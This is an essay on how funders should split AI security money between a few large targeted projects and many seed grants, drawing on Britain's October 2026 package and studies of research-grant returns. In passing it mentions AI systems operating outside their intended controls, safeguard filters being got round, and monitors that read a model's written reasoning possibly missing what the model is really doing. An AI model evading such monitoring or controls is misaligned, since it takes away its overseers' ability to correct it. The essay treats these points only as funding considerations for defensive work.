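# Funding AI security: a few targeted projects or many seed grants

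## What the choice is and who makes it

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and attack, protecting people from misused or misbehaving AI, and using AI to defend other systems. Governments, charitable foundations, investors and AI companies pay for this work, and each must decide how to divide the money. A funder can study a problem, choose one solution and fund it on a large scale, or it can give small first grants to many teams and see which make progress. A funder can also do some of both, so the decision is often about how much to spend on each.

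AI security work is varied. By October 2026, British officials had run two pilots in which AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Five departments at the University of Oxford support a first group of ten doctoral students studying how to secure AI and machine-learning systems themselves. The British government set its own scope for the field in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse in the institute's remit, but excluded bias and freedom of speech.

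### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced AI funding that CNA put at around £600 million. Security problems in the preceding months partly explain the timing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

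HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four programmes under AI security. The largest is a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of that, £100 million goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, gets another £120 million. A National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre gets £70 million to use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A National Cyber Shield, a defence built from AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision), gets £60 million.

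The same statement has a string of smaller lines for industry, jobs and local government, and the Budget itself then added to the list.

| Line (£ million) | 24 October | After the Budget of 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | 100 |
| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | 65 | 65 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 70 |
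| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 60 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | – | 40 |
| Cyber security of public services | – | 24 |
| **Security lines together** | **415** | **479** |
| Sovereign AI Fund (shares in British AI companies) | 60 | 60 |
| Research and development procurement | 60 | 80 |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | – | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | 23 |
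| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | 18 |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | 15 |
| **All lines together** | **621** | **765** |

The lines that HM Treasury priced on 24 October add up to £621 million, which supports CNA's round figure. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives the same total. In the later column, the £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities comes from Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), as does the £40 million unit, whose staff will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The higher procurement figure and the Pathfinder Fund come from *Budget Bytes* (2026), a tally by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms. Both sources put the total at more than £700 million. The £765 million in the table assumes that no lines overlap.

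The table leaves out the best-publicised sum, up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Biosecurity Lab, because it isn't cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes OpenAI's half as compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic's as up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits can cover computing costs but not biologists' salaries or the cost of fitting out a laboratory, and they tie the lab's work to two suppliers' models. Adding them to the public £100 million to get a "£300 million lab" therefore overstates what its managers can freely spend.

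Three institutions, the AI Security Institute, the Biosecurity Lab and the vulnerability centre, receive £290 million of the £415 million in security money, or 70%. After the Budget, the share is 69%, counting the new agentic unit as a fourth institution. Across the four programmes, the Treasury explicitly set aside only a £25 million challenge fund within the Cyber Shield for outside innovators, about 6% of the money. Outsiders will also get something from other lines, since the procurement scheme covers both AI security and health care, but the Treasury did not say how the scheme's money is split between the two.

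Much of the biosecurity money is arguably public health spending, because countermeasures against a pathogen are useful whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak. Excluding all £165 million of it leaves £250 million in the October security lines. The institute and the vulnerability centre receive 76% of that, which makes the package look slightly more concentrated.

### Seed grants, targeted projects and broad portfolios

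A seed grant is a small first award, usually under £1 million, that a funder makes before anyone has shown that the approach works. The AI Security Institute opened its first grant fund, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives the maximum award as £200,000 a project. Among other things, the fund invited research on controls that let people monitor an AI system acting on its own, and step in. With £200,000, a small team can try out one such control and report whether it is worth more money, but probably can't build one that a power company would install.

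A broad portfolio is many such awards made at once, to different teams and approaches, with the expectation that most will lead to little. That expectation distinguishes a portfolio from a long list of grants, though ministers seldom mention it when they announce funding. The Challenge Fund is a modest portfolio. It had £5 million for four problem areas and took applications from researchers anywhere in the world. If every winner asked for the maximum, the money would fund 25 grants. The institute has since led a larger round, the Alignment Project.

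A targeted project is a large award for one problem and one solution, both of which the funder chooses after study, with tests that the project must pass. The National Cyber Shield fits several parts of this definition. SecurityWeek (2026) quotes the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as saying in May that her staff had drawn up a blueprint for a national defence run by AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, published fuller plans in July and asked universities, infrastructure operators and AI companies to help. The £60 million came in October, after the government had identified the problem, proposed a solution and done some study. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes the money as paying for a first phase, but the announcements set no test that the Shield must pass before a second phase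 begins.

The Shield is also a mixture, since its £25 million challenge fund could pay for a handful of big contracts or a hundred small grants. The Treasury didn't say how large the awards would be.

### Three things people call concentration

A critic who calls the British package concentrated might mean that few organisations receive the money, that it supports few approaches, or that few funders supply it. A package can easily be concentrated in one of these senses but not the others, and much argument about grant-making goes wrong because people switch between them.

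The 70% figure above concerns only recipients, and doesn't show how many different ideas the money supports. The AI Security Institute is one recipient, but it runs its own research and also funds outside teams, so £120 million for the institute could support a hundred different ideas or only three. It is just as possible for a funder to give sixty universities a grant each and find that all of them are training the same sort of filter to catch the same sort of attack. The list of recipients would look diverse, but a single discovery about how to get round such filters could make all sixty projects worthless.

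The number of funders also matters because when one body pays for most of a field, the field shares its blind spots, and a change of minister or donor can stop work that was going well. British officials have made some effort to bring in other money. In November 2024 they launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of universities, intelligence agencies and industry that includes the ten Oxford students. They put in £8.22 million and invited companies to add more, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. The Cabinet Office also intends the Biosecurity Lab to draw on both philanthropic and public funds.

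A single fund controls how many recipients and approaches it backs, but it has little say over how many other funders there are. Their number affects how narrowly it can reasonably focus. A small foundation can spend its whole budget on one neglected idea because other funders are paying for the alternatives. But if a treasury that supplies most of a country's money for AI security backs only one idea, most of the country's funding in the field goes to that idea.

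### How governments, foundations and investors decide

In government, ministers fix the large sums and officials choose most of the recipients. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the AI Security Institute's earlier £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The October money was additional. In return, ministers want public safety, jobs, domestic firms and less dependence on foreign technology, and the October statement offers all of these. They can pay through a budget for an institution, a grant competition, a procurement contract, a prize for a finished result, or a purchase of shares. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reads the British strategy as forming institutions outside existing departments. That description fits the Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, better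 than the AI Security Institute, which Civil Service World described in 2025 as a directorate of the science department.

A philanthropic funder gives away money from one or a few donors. Typically its staff get to know a field, invite or screen applications, and write a case for each grant, and then a board or the donor approves the grant. Some foundations let staff approve small grants alone. Donors want results such as a lower chance of a catastrophe or a published method that anyone can use, which are much harder to measure than profit. Foundations have more freedom than ministries to pay for work abroad or for unpopular ideas, and they don't have to explain failed grants to a parliamentary committee. This freedom also means that few outsiders can correct a donor who is wrong.

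Venture investors buy shares in young companies in a series of rounds, starting with the seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. The partners of a venture firm choose the companies. They invest mostly money from pension funds, endowments and rich families, and they need to sell the shares years later for far more than they paid. They expect many of their companies to fail and hope that the gains from one or two will cover the losses. A venture firm therefore resembles a funder with a broad portfolio, but it counts only the value that a company can charge for. A tool that banks will buy can attract investors, but nobody can sell a proof that a whole class of safeguards can't work, even though it might be worth more to the public. Unlike a company that raises a seed round, a team that takes a seed grant normally gives up no shares.

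Governments sometimes act as investors too. The 2025 Spending Review set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies, and the 2026 Budget added £60 million for investment and £80 million for procurement.

### A fund with £30 million

A fund with £30 million for AI security and freedom over how to spend it could make three awards of £10 million or sixty of £0.5 million. Either plan would use all the money, if the fund pays its own running costs from another source. It could also combine the two sizes, with one award of £10 million and forty of £0.5 million, for example.

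An award of £0.5 million is two and a half times the Challenge Fund's ceiling, enough for a small team to do more than a first trial. An award of £10 million is larger than the public money that started the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The whole fund is about 7% of the security budget lines the Treasury announced on 24 October, so its managers can assume that others are paying for a good deal of AI security work, though not necessarily the work the managers would choose.

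One failure among three awards would lose a third of the money, whereas half of sixty awards could fail and £15 million would still have gone to projects that worked. However, a project that works at £0.5 million may protect nobody until someone pays for the next stage. The number of awards also doesn't determine the number of approaches. The fund could give three large awards to three rival solutions to one problem, or sixty small ones to teams who all have the same idea.

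## Working out what a larger grant buys

Whether the £30 million fund should make three awards or sixty depends heavily on how much more a project achieves with a larger grant. Let v(x) be the value of a project's results when its grant is x million pounds. The graph of v(x) is the project's return curve. Value can be anything the funder wants more of and can add up across projects, such as serious flaws found or break-ins prevented.

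If a fund splits a budget B equally among n similar projects, each gets x = B/n and the total value is n·v(x). This equals B·v(x)/x, the budget multiplied by the value per pound. The fund can't change B, so it should choose the grant size x at which v(x)/x is highest.

With diminishing returns, each extra pound adds less value than the one before, so value per pound falls as the grant grows and many small grants achieve more than a few large ones. With increasing returns, each extra pound adds more, so the fund should make as few grants as it can. An S-shaped curve starts flat because the project needs a certain sum before it can do much, then climbs steeply, and levels off as the project runs out of good uses for money. Value per pound is then highest for a medium-sized grant, at the point where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve.

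The table applies three possible curves to the fund's £30 million.

| Plan (£ million) | v = x^0.5 | v = x^1.2 | Nothing up to 4, then v = (x − 4)^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 awards of 10 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 7.3 |
| 4 awards of 7.5 | 11.0 | 44.9 | 7.5 |
| 1 award of 10 and 40 of 0.5 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 2.4 |
| 60 awards of 0.5 | 42.4 | 26.1 | 0 |

The figures can be compared only within a column, because each curve has its own units. With v = x^0.5, sixty grants produce 4.5 times as much value as three. With v = x^1.2, they produce a little over half as much. For any curve of the form x^b, the ratio of sixty grants' value to three's is 20^(1−b), because each large award is twenty times the size of a small one. The choice is therefore very sensitive to b. When b is 0.9, sixty grants produce only 35% more value than three, and the extra cost of choosing and supervising them might well cancel that gain.

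In the last column, nothing works below £4 million, so the sixty grants achieve nothing. Value per pound peaks at £8 million, twice the minimum, and four awards of £7.5 million come out slightly ahead of three of £10 million. Seven awards of just under £4.3 million would each clear the minimum, but together they would give only 3.7. So a funder who finds out the minimum and pays barely more than that to fit in more projects can lose half the value.

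The mixed plan is never the best, but it gets at least 70% of the best total under either of the first two curves. A fund that doesn't know which of the two applies might accept the mixed plan for that reason.

All of this assumes that the projects are alike and that their values add up. The values of rival attempts at the same problem don't add up, because a second solution is worth much less once the first one works.

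### Which AI security work has a minimum cost

Secure hardware probably has the highest minimum useful grant. One example is a chip that keeps a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief would want to copy) encrypted while the model runs. A team has to design the chip, pay for a manufacturing run and hire people to try to break into it. Half the money would buy a design that nobody has attacked. Experiments on large training runs also need a large minimum grant. If a safeguard's behaviour in a small model says little about how it would behave in a large one, researchers must train or retrain a large model to test it, which they couldn't do with a tenth of the computing budget.

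Other work can start with one salary. A researcher looking for ways round a released model's safeguards needs a computer and paid access to the model. Proving what a monitoring system can and can't detect takes even less, as does building many small open-source tools. These projects can still use more money, but they can produce something with the first £100,000.

The £4 million threshold is invented. A real fund could ask each applicant what the team would deliver for £0.5 million, £4 million and £10 million, and look for the amount at which the team could deliver a different kind of result rather than more of the same. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate the minimum they need, so the fund would want an engineer with no stake in the project to check the answers.

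There is a theoretical argument that minimum costs shouldn't matter much. *Theoretical research without projects* (Navascués and Budroni, 2018) considers a research group whose grant falls on a stretch of its curve with increasing returns. The group could spend at a low rate for part of the grant period and at a high rate for the rest. If output is proportional to time, its results are a weighted average of what the two rates produce. That average lies on a straight line above the dip in the curve, so a sensible group never shows increasing returns.

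Navascués and Budroni also point out that this argument has limits, because a thousand postdoctoral researchers can't open up a new line of research in one day. Similarly, £0.5 million isn't much use to a project that needs £10 million over two years, because it would pay for about five weeks at full scale. Changing the schedule doesn't help when the minimum is the price of a single purchase, such as a manufacturing run. The argument works best for the theoretical research that Navascués and Budroni had in mind, and it gives some reason to expect diminishing returns from the mathematical parts of AI security.

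Somebody else can also pay a team's minimum cost. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives shared facilities, such as telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases, as one reason to concentrate funding. The AI security equivalent might be a computing cluster, or a laboratory where any team can have its hardware attacked. A £10 million facility like this could make £0.5 million grants worthwhile for teams that otherwise couldn't start. The mixed plan would then do much better than it does in the table.

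### Measured returns on research grants

Researchers have tried to estimate the curve from data. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who won grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) in 2002. They compared each researcher's grant money over four years with four measures of impact: papers, citations to those papers, citations to the researcher's most cited paper, and papers among roughly the top 5% in the discipline. They assumed that impact equals aF^b, where F is funding, and estimated b, the same exponent as in the worked example.

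The estimates run from 0.22 to 1.14. Seven of the twelve main ones are clearly below 1. The other five, including all three for total citations, are consistent with constant returns, under which grant size makes no difference. Taken literally, the estimate of 0.40 for animal biology papers would mean that sixty small grants yield six times as many papers as three large ones. The estimate of 0.84 for chemistry papers would mean 1.6 times as many, and the 1.14 for chemistry citations would mean a third fewer citations. Funding also explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, and only 3% for some measures.

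Fortin and Currie then compared one researcher who had twice the average grant with two who each had the average grant. On average, the better-funded researcher's top paper would get 58% more citations than the top paper of either researcher in the pair. But it would get 14% fewer than the better of the pair's two top papers, because researchers with the same funding vary so widely. The pair also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited. These results are useful to an AI security funder, who usually cares more about the best result than the total number of papers.

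*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016), a much larger Canadian study, matched C$8.1 billion in grants awarded between 1998 and 2012 with the publications of 12,720 researchers in Quebec. The exponents ranged from 0.08 to 0.32 across health, social science, and natural science and engineering. On those figures, small grants produce far more per dollar than large ones.

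But when they removed statistical outliers, only 60 of the 3,142 researchers in natural science and engineering, the field's exponent for papers in the top 10% by citations rose from 0.24 to 1.22. At 1.22, three large grants would produce almost twice as many top papers as sixty small ones. This field is the closest of the three to AI security, and top-10% papers are arguably the most relevant measure, so the result weakens the study's support for small grants.

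Whether to trust the 1.22 depends on who the outliers were. They included the field's twenty best-funded researchers, who on average had 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published five times as many papers. Many were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suspect that some lent their reputations to applications while co-applicants did the research. If so, their records are poor evidence of what a working team does with a large grant. But excluding them removes most of the evidence on very large grants, leaving data mainly on small and medium ones. Even without the outliers, a more flexible curve for the field turned down above roughly C$300,000 per researcher a year, which suggests that the best size is somewhere in the middle.

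*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Nineteen tested how output varied with grant size, and 17 of those found a negative relation, no relation, or returns that flattened or diminished above some threshold. The other two found that more money was associated with more output or citations, but didn't check whether returns began to fall at some point.

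Seventeen out of nineteen is weaker evidence than it looks. Returns that diminish above a threshold are compatible with an S-shaped curve, and Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. The thresholds also vary a lot. In American general medical science, output per laboratory fell once funding passed about $750,000, whereas in basic research on mental health, returns began to diminish at around $4.5 million. More than half of the 92 papers concern the United States or Canada, and biomedicine dominates. Results for centres of excellence, the biggest awards in the review, are mixed. A Japanese programme raised output in four of eight fields, and a study of twelve Scandinavian centres found that already strong groups gained less than little-known ones.

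Citations may reward safe work in established fields, so a measure of new ideas is a useful check. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They counted the "emerging keywords" in each grant-holder's papers, meaning subject terms whose use was about to grow unusually fast. People with larger grants generally produced more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, those under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen.

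That comparison and the Canadian studies share a problem. Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything a researcher published in the six years after the grant began by the amount of the grant. But a university professor has a salary, students and perhaps other grants, and would have published something anyway. Dividing that output by a small grant makes the grant look very productive.

The same thing can make b look too low. Imagine a professor who writes four papers with no grant and one more for every $20,000. She writes five with $20,000 and six with $40,000. Each dollar buys as much as the last, but doubling the grant raises her output by only 20%, which an analyst would record as an exponent of about 0.26. If an AI security fund pays a new team's entire costs, the team would produce no papers without the grant. The fund's true exponent could therefore be well above the Canadian ones, and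 small grants would then have less of an advantage, or none.

NSERC itself has moved towards larger grants. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) traces NSERC's awards from 2001 to 2024 and finds that total funding rose while the number of funded projects fell, especially after 2017. It doesn't measure whether the change helped.

### New directions or more of the same

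A larger grant might also change what a team does. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant. They randomly varied its size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options: riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to current work, bigger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate results.

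Raising the grant from $100,000 to $2 million, the same twentyfold step as from £0.5 million to £10 million, increased the share of people choosing a bigger version of their existing work by about 8 percentage points. The average share across all grant sizes was 61%. The share choosing less related work fell by about 5 points. After Myers and Tham corrected for having tested ten effects at once, the rise in bigger projects remained convincing, but the fall in less related work could have been chance (p = 0.12). The effects are small, as Myers and Tham say.

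The random assignment matters because in real programmes the people who get large grants differ from those who get small ones. But the money was imaginary, and only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. Evidence from real grants partly points the other way. Myers and Tham discuss a 2011 comparison by Azoulay and colleagues, in which biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, changed direction more often than scientists with ordinary government grants, and had more big successes and more failures. Their grants were larger, but also longer and less restrictive, so the comparison can't show how much the size contributed.

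For an AI security fund that wants new ideas, this is at most a mild reason to prefer small grants. A £10 million award to an established group will probably buy more of that group's current research, which is fine if the fund chose the group for that research. If the fund wants the group to try something else, it should write that into the award.

### Picking better teams

The calculation so far assumes that all projects are equally productive, but real projects differ. If the fund can pick teams that are far better than average, a few large grants can produce more value than many small ones, even with diminishing returns. Under v = x^0.5, the three chosen teams would have to be about 4.5 times as productive as the average of the sixty to break even.

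Differences on that scale may exist. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for another $250,000 or $1 million of research money, and used the answers to estimate how productive the professors believed they were. By this measure, researchers at the 90th percentile within narrow fields were roughly 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. In the paper's model, reallocating money and administrative duties among researchers in the same broad field, with total funding unchanged, raised output by 130% to 160%.

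The best allocation in the model was about as unequal as the real one. Nearly all the gain came from giving the money to different people rather than from changing how concentrated the funding was. If that is right, a funder gains more from choosing teams carefully than from deciding whether to make three grants or sixty.

Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because they rest on hypothetical choices and people's opinions of themselves. They found that rank, age, past grants and publications did little to predict who had too much money or too little. Fortin and Currie are also pessimistic about picking out who should get more. Canadian researchers whose grants rose didn't go on to publish more on average, although those who had done well in one four-year period tended to do well in the next. So past results identify productive people, but not necessarily people who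 would produce more with extra money.

Getting a grant at all may matter more than getting a bigger one. *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* (2025), a study of German psychologists, compared people with their own earlier records and found that grants raised publications by 44% above what those records predicted. This comparison accounts for winners having been better to begin with, but not for the possibility that people win grants just as their work is taking off. Together with the Canadian result, the finding would fit a pattern in which output rises steeply with the first money and then levels off, which favours small grants. But psychology research is cheap, and work on a secure chip might follow the opposite pattern, with little gained until the grant is large.

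### Applying the evidence to AI security

Papers and citations are a poor measure of security. A team that finds a serious flaw in a safeguard and reports it privately to the company may publish nothing for a year. A £10 million project that turns a known method into software hospitals can run may never produce a paper that academics cite. That project would look like a waste of money in the studies, so they are probably biased against large awards that get a defence into use.

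Funders in these studies also chose whom to fund and how much to give. They presumably gave more to people they expected to do well, which should make large grants look better than they are. Large grants mostly look worse anyway, which strengthens the case for small ones. But some researchers get large grants because their work is expensive, and counting papers per dollar makes them look less productive. Fortin and Currie think this matters little for NSERC's grants, because the council expects most applications to have normal costs. It could matter a great deal in AI security, where some projects need only a laptop and others need chip fabrication.

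The most serious gap is that the Canadian studies don't count money for major equipment and buildings, which comes from a separate funder, the Canada Foundation for Innovation. Mongeon and colleagues excluded its grants, and Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had one. The Canadian exponents therefore describe running costs after someone else has paid for the expensive equipment. They can't show whether a project fails below £4 million, because the data include hardly any projects of that sort.

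Grant size also limits how far the Quebec data apply. A £0.5 million grant that supports three senior researchers for two years provides very roughly C$150,000 per researcher a year, within the range of the Quebec data. A £10 million grant on the same terms provides about C$3 million per researcher a year, ten times the level at which the curve for natural science and engineering turned down. Very few researchers in Quebec had that much funding, and many of those who did were running departments.

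For research that a few people can do with ordinary computers, the evidence still favours small grants, though by less than the lowest exponents imply. It is reasonable to assume a b of 0.7 to 0.9, which makes sixty grants between 1.3 and 2.5 times as good as three. A fund could easily lose that advantage by choosing or supervising teams badly.

For hardware, large training runs and anything else with a high minimum cost, the engineering estimate should carry more weight than all of these studies. If a credible estimate puts the minimum at £4 million, the fund should offer about £8 million or leave the project to a richer funder. A £0.5 million grant for such a project makes sense only if it buys something useful in its own right, such as a design study to assess whether the £8 million would be well spent.

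## Deciding how many approaches to back at once

The return curves add up the value of every project, so they can't show how many rival attempts at one problem to back. When any one success would solve the problem, the fund needs to know the chance that at least one attempt works and how much each extra attempt raises it.

### Nelson's argument

The economist Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, made the classic case for parallel approaches in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He recommended them most strongly for projects that seek a large technical advance, when it is unclear which design is best and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. He illustrated the idea in a 1961 paper with a hypothetical fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) re-examines the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

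Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force tests its prototypes, then finishes one good design, or a poor one if none are good.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
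|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

A second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Two prototypes are therefore quicker and cheaper than one. A third saves only $7.2 million, so it is worth building only for the time it saves. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner, which makes three the best number.

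Scherer added the last row. Nelson had compared building one prototype with building several at once, and ignored the option of building one and starting another only if the first disappoints. This sequential plan is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. On these numbers, it beats every parallel plan if each month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

Scherer also objects to treating the loss from delay as fixed. Each month of delay forfeits the benefit the solution would have brought that month, so a more valuable solution justifies more simultaneous attempts. In AI security the benefit may be large, because attackers can use better AI models as soon as companies release them. If nobody will need a proof for ten years, a fund can try one idea at a time.

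Nelson's argument depends on two facts about research. People can't pick the best design at the outset, and they learn a lot from cheap early work. His colleagues at RAND had evidence on both. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared early and late estimates of production costs for 22 military aircraft and missiles. On average the late estimate was 6.5 times the early one, or about four times without one extreme missile. Adjusting for inflation and smaller orders reduced the average to between 2.4 and 3.2. Multiplying every early estimate by three wouldn't have fixed the problem, because late estimates were about 1.2 times the early ones for cargo planes and tankers but four to six times for missiles.

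Designs also changed. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) found that only three of 24 weapons projects ended up with the engine their designers first chose. Klein also reported that a preliminary model of a jet engine, costing $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study. Serious faults could still turn up after a developer had spent $150 million, but once a third to a half of the money was spent, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good.

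Klein thought the evidence was limited, and that early tests were cheap for some technologies but not others. Preliminary tests of missile guidance cost much less, relative to the whole project, than tests of large solid-fuel engines. AI security projects probably differ in the same way. A team can try a new way of monitoring AI systems on an existing model within weeks, so a fund can back ten methods and drop eight without losing much. Teams can learn far less about a secure chip before it is manufactured.

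The American atomic bomb programme is the most famous case of parallel approaches. In 1942 officials were backing five ways of making the fissile material, at an expected $100 million each. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of two favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later, and other methods supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Few funders could afford to copy the programme, but it suggests that even a careful study may not identify the winner, since some of the best physicists alive favoured the centrifuge.

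### The chance of at least one success

If n approaches each succeed independently with probability p, they all fail with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^n.

If the £30 million fund makes sixty seed grants with a 2% chance of success each, it has a 70% chance of at least one success. Three targeted projects with a 25% chance each give it a 58% chance, and one targeted project plus forty seed grants gives it 67%. The £10 million for one targeted project could instead pay for twenty seed grants, which together have a 33% chance of at least one success. A targeted project therefore needs about a 33% chance of success to match them.

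Even the best plan can leave a high risk that every trial fails. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year for about two decades. If all the trials must run in the same year, the most profitable number is 108, and they all fail about a third of the time. Scherer found that the best number of trials rises as each one becomes less likely to work, as long as success is valuable enough to justify the search.

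The comparison between 70% and 58% is fair only if success means the same thing in both plans. A successful seed may still need another £10 million, which this fund will have no money left to provide. The sixty seeds lose their advantage if fewer than about 71% of the successful ones get that funding and go on to work.

It also disappears if each seed's chance of success is 1.4% rather than 2%, and no funder can tell those two rates apart by judgement. Records wouldn't help much either, because a funder would need the outcomes of roughly 2,000 comparable grants to distinguish the rates with reasonable confidence. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund could make only about 25 grants at its maximum award. A funder would learn very little from seeing sixty seeds all fail, because that happens 30% of the time at a 2% success rate and 42% of the time at 1.4%.

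The 25% estimate for a targeted project is no more reliable. Marshall and Meckling's figures cover costs rather than chances of success, but both estimates usually come from the same people, who want the contract. Marshall and Meckling also complain that experts often call a project "technically feasible" without giving a cost or a date, so nobody can check the prediction. An AI security fund should ask for the probability that a project will pass a specific test by a given month and within a given budget.

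Nobody can estimate these numbers well one at a time, but comparing them may be easier. The fund can ask several independent engineers whether the £10 million project is more likely to work than the best of twenty small attempts at the same problem. If they can't agree, the arithmetic gives little reason to prefer either plan, and the fund should decide on other grounds, such as whether early tests are cheap.

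### Hits-based giving

Some funders accept a very high failure rate. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He was then a leader of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failing. His simplest example compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths with another that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he regards them as equally good.

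Karnofsky supports this with two historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. He concludes that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that already has both has probably found other backers. He would also let a few well-informed people decide, since a large committee tends to choose projects that nobody objects to.

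The historical cases are weaker support than they look, because Karnofsky picked them for having succeeded. They show that hits exist, but a funder also needs to know how many similar grants failed. Later that year Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 towards it.

A count might not tell us much, though. Scherer simulated throwing darts at a board of 100 cells, most of them worth little and a few worth a fortune. The average payoff was about $7,000. When he threw 20 darts at each of 40 boards, the 800 darts earned an average of about $12,000 because some happened to land on the richest cells. If payoffs in AI security are similarly uneven, we can't tell from sixty grants whether the people choosing them have good judgement or good luck.

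This lets a funder excuse every failure as a brave bet. *Feedback from where*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for donors and researchers), makes a related complaint about weak feedback. One of its examples is Open Philanthropy giving community members money to re-grant based on their reputations, rather than on a record of spending money well or on specific plans.

Failures can also do harm, which the example of the 500 deaths leaves out. If a hospital trusts an AI filter that doesn't work, it may drop other precautions that worked. Karnofsky does advise funders to consider the worst plausible result as well as the best, and this advice probably matters more in security than in most fields.

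His basic reasoning about averages is sound, but it doesn't favour small grants over large ones. On the figures above, sixty seeds produce 1.2 successes on average and three targeted projects produce 0.75. If the successes solve different problems, their values add up, and the targeted plan is better whenever one of its successes is worth more than 1.6 times a seed success. That is easy to believe if the targeted project ends with a working defence and the seed ends with a paper.

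### Shared assumptions and the small number of funders

The arithmetic so far treats the sixty results as independent. They won't be if the fund's staff prefer a particular kind of idea. Suppose every seed project tries to catch misbehaving AI systems by reading the reasoning the systems write out before they act. All sixty projects then depend on the premise that the written reasoning reflects what the system is really doing.

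If that premise has a 60% chance of being true and each seed's overall chance of success stays at 2%, a seed has a 3.3% chance when the premise is true and none when it is false. The chance of at least one success is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.967^60), or 52%. That is 18 points lower than before, and lower than the 58% for three independent targeted projects. More grants of the same kind would barely help, because the chance can never exceed 60%.

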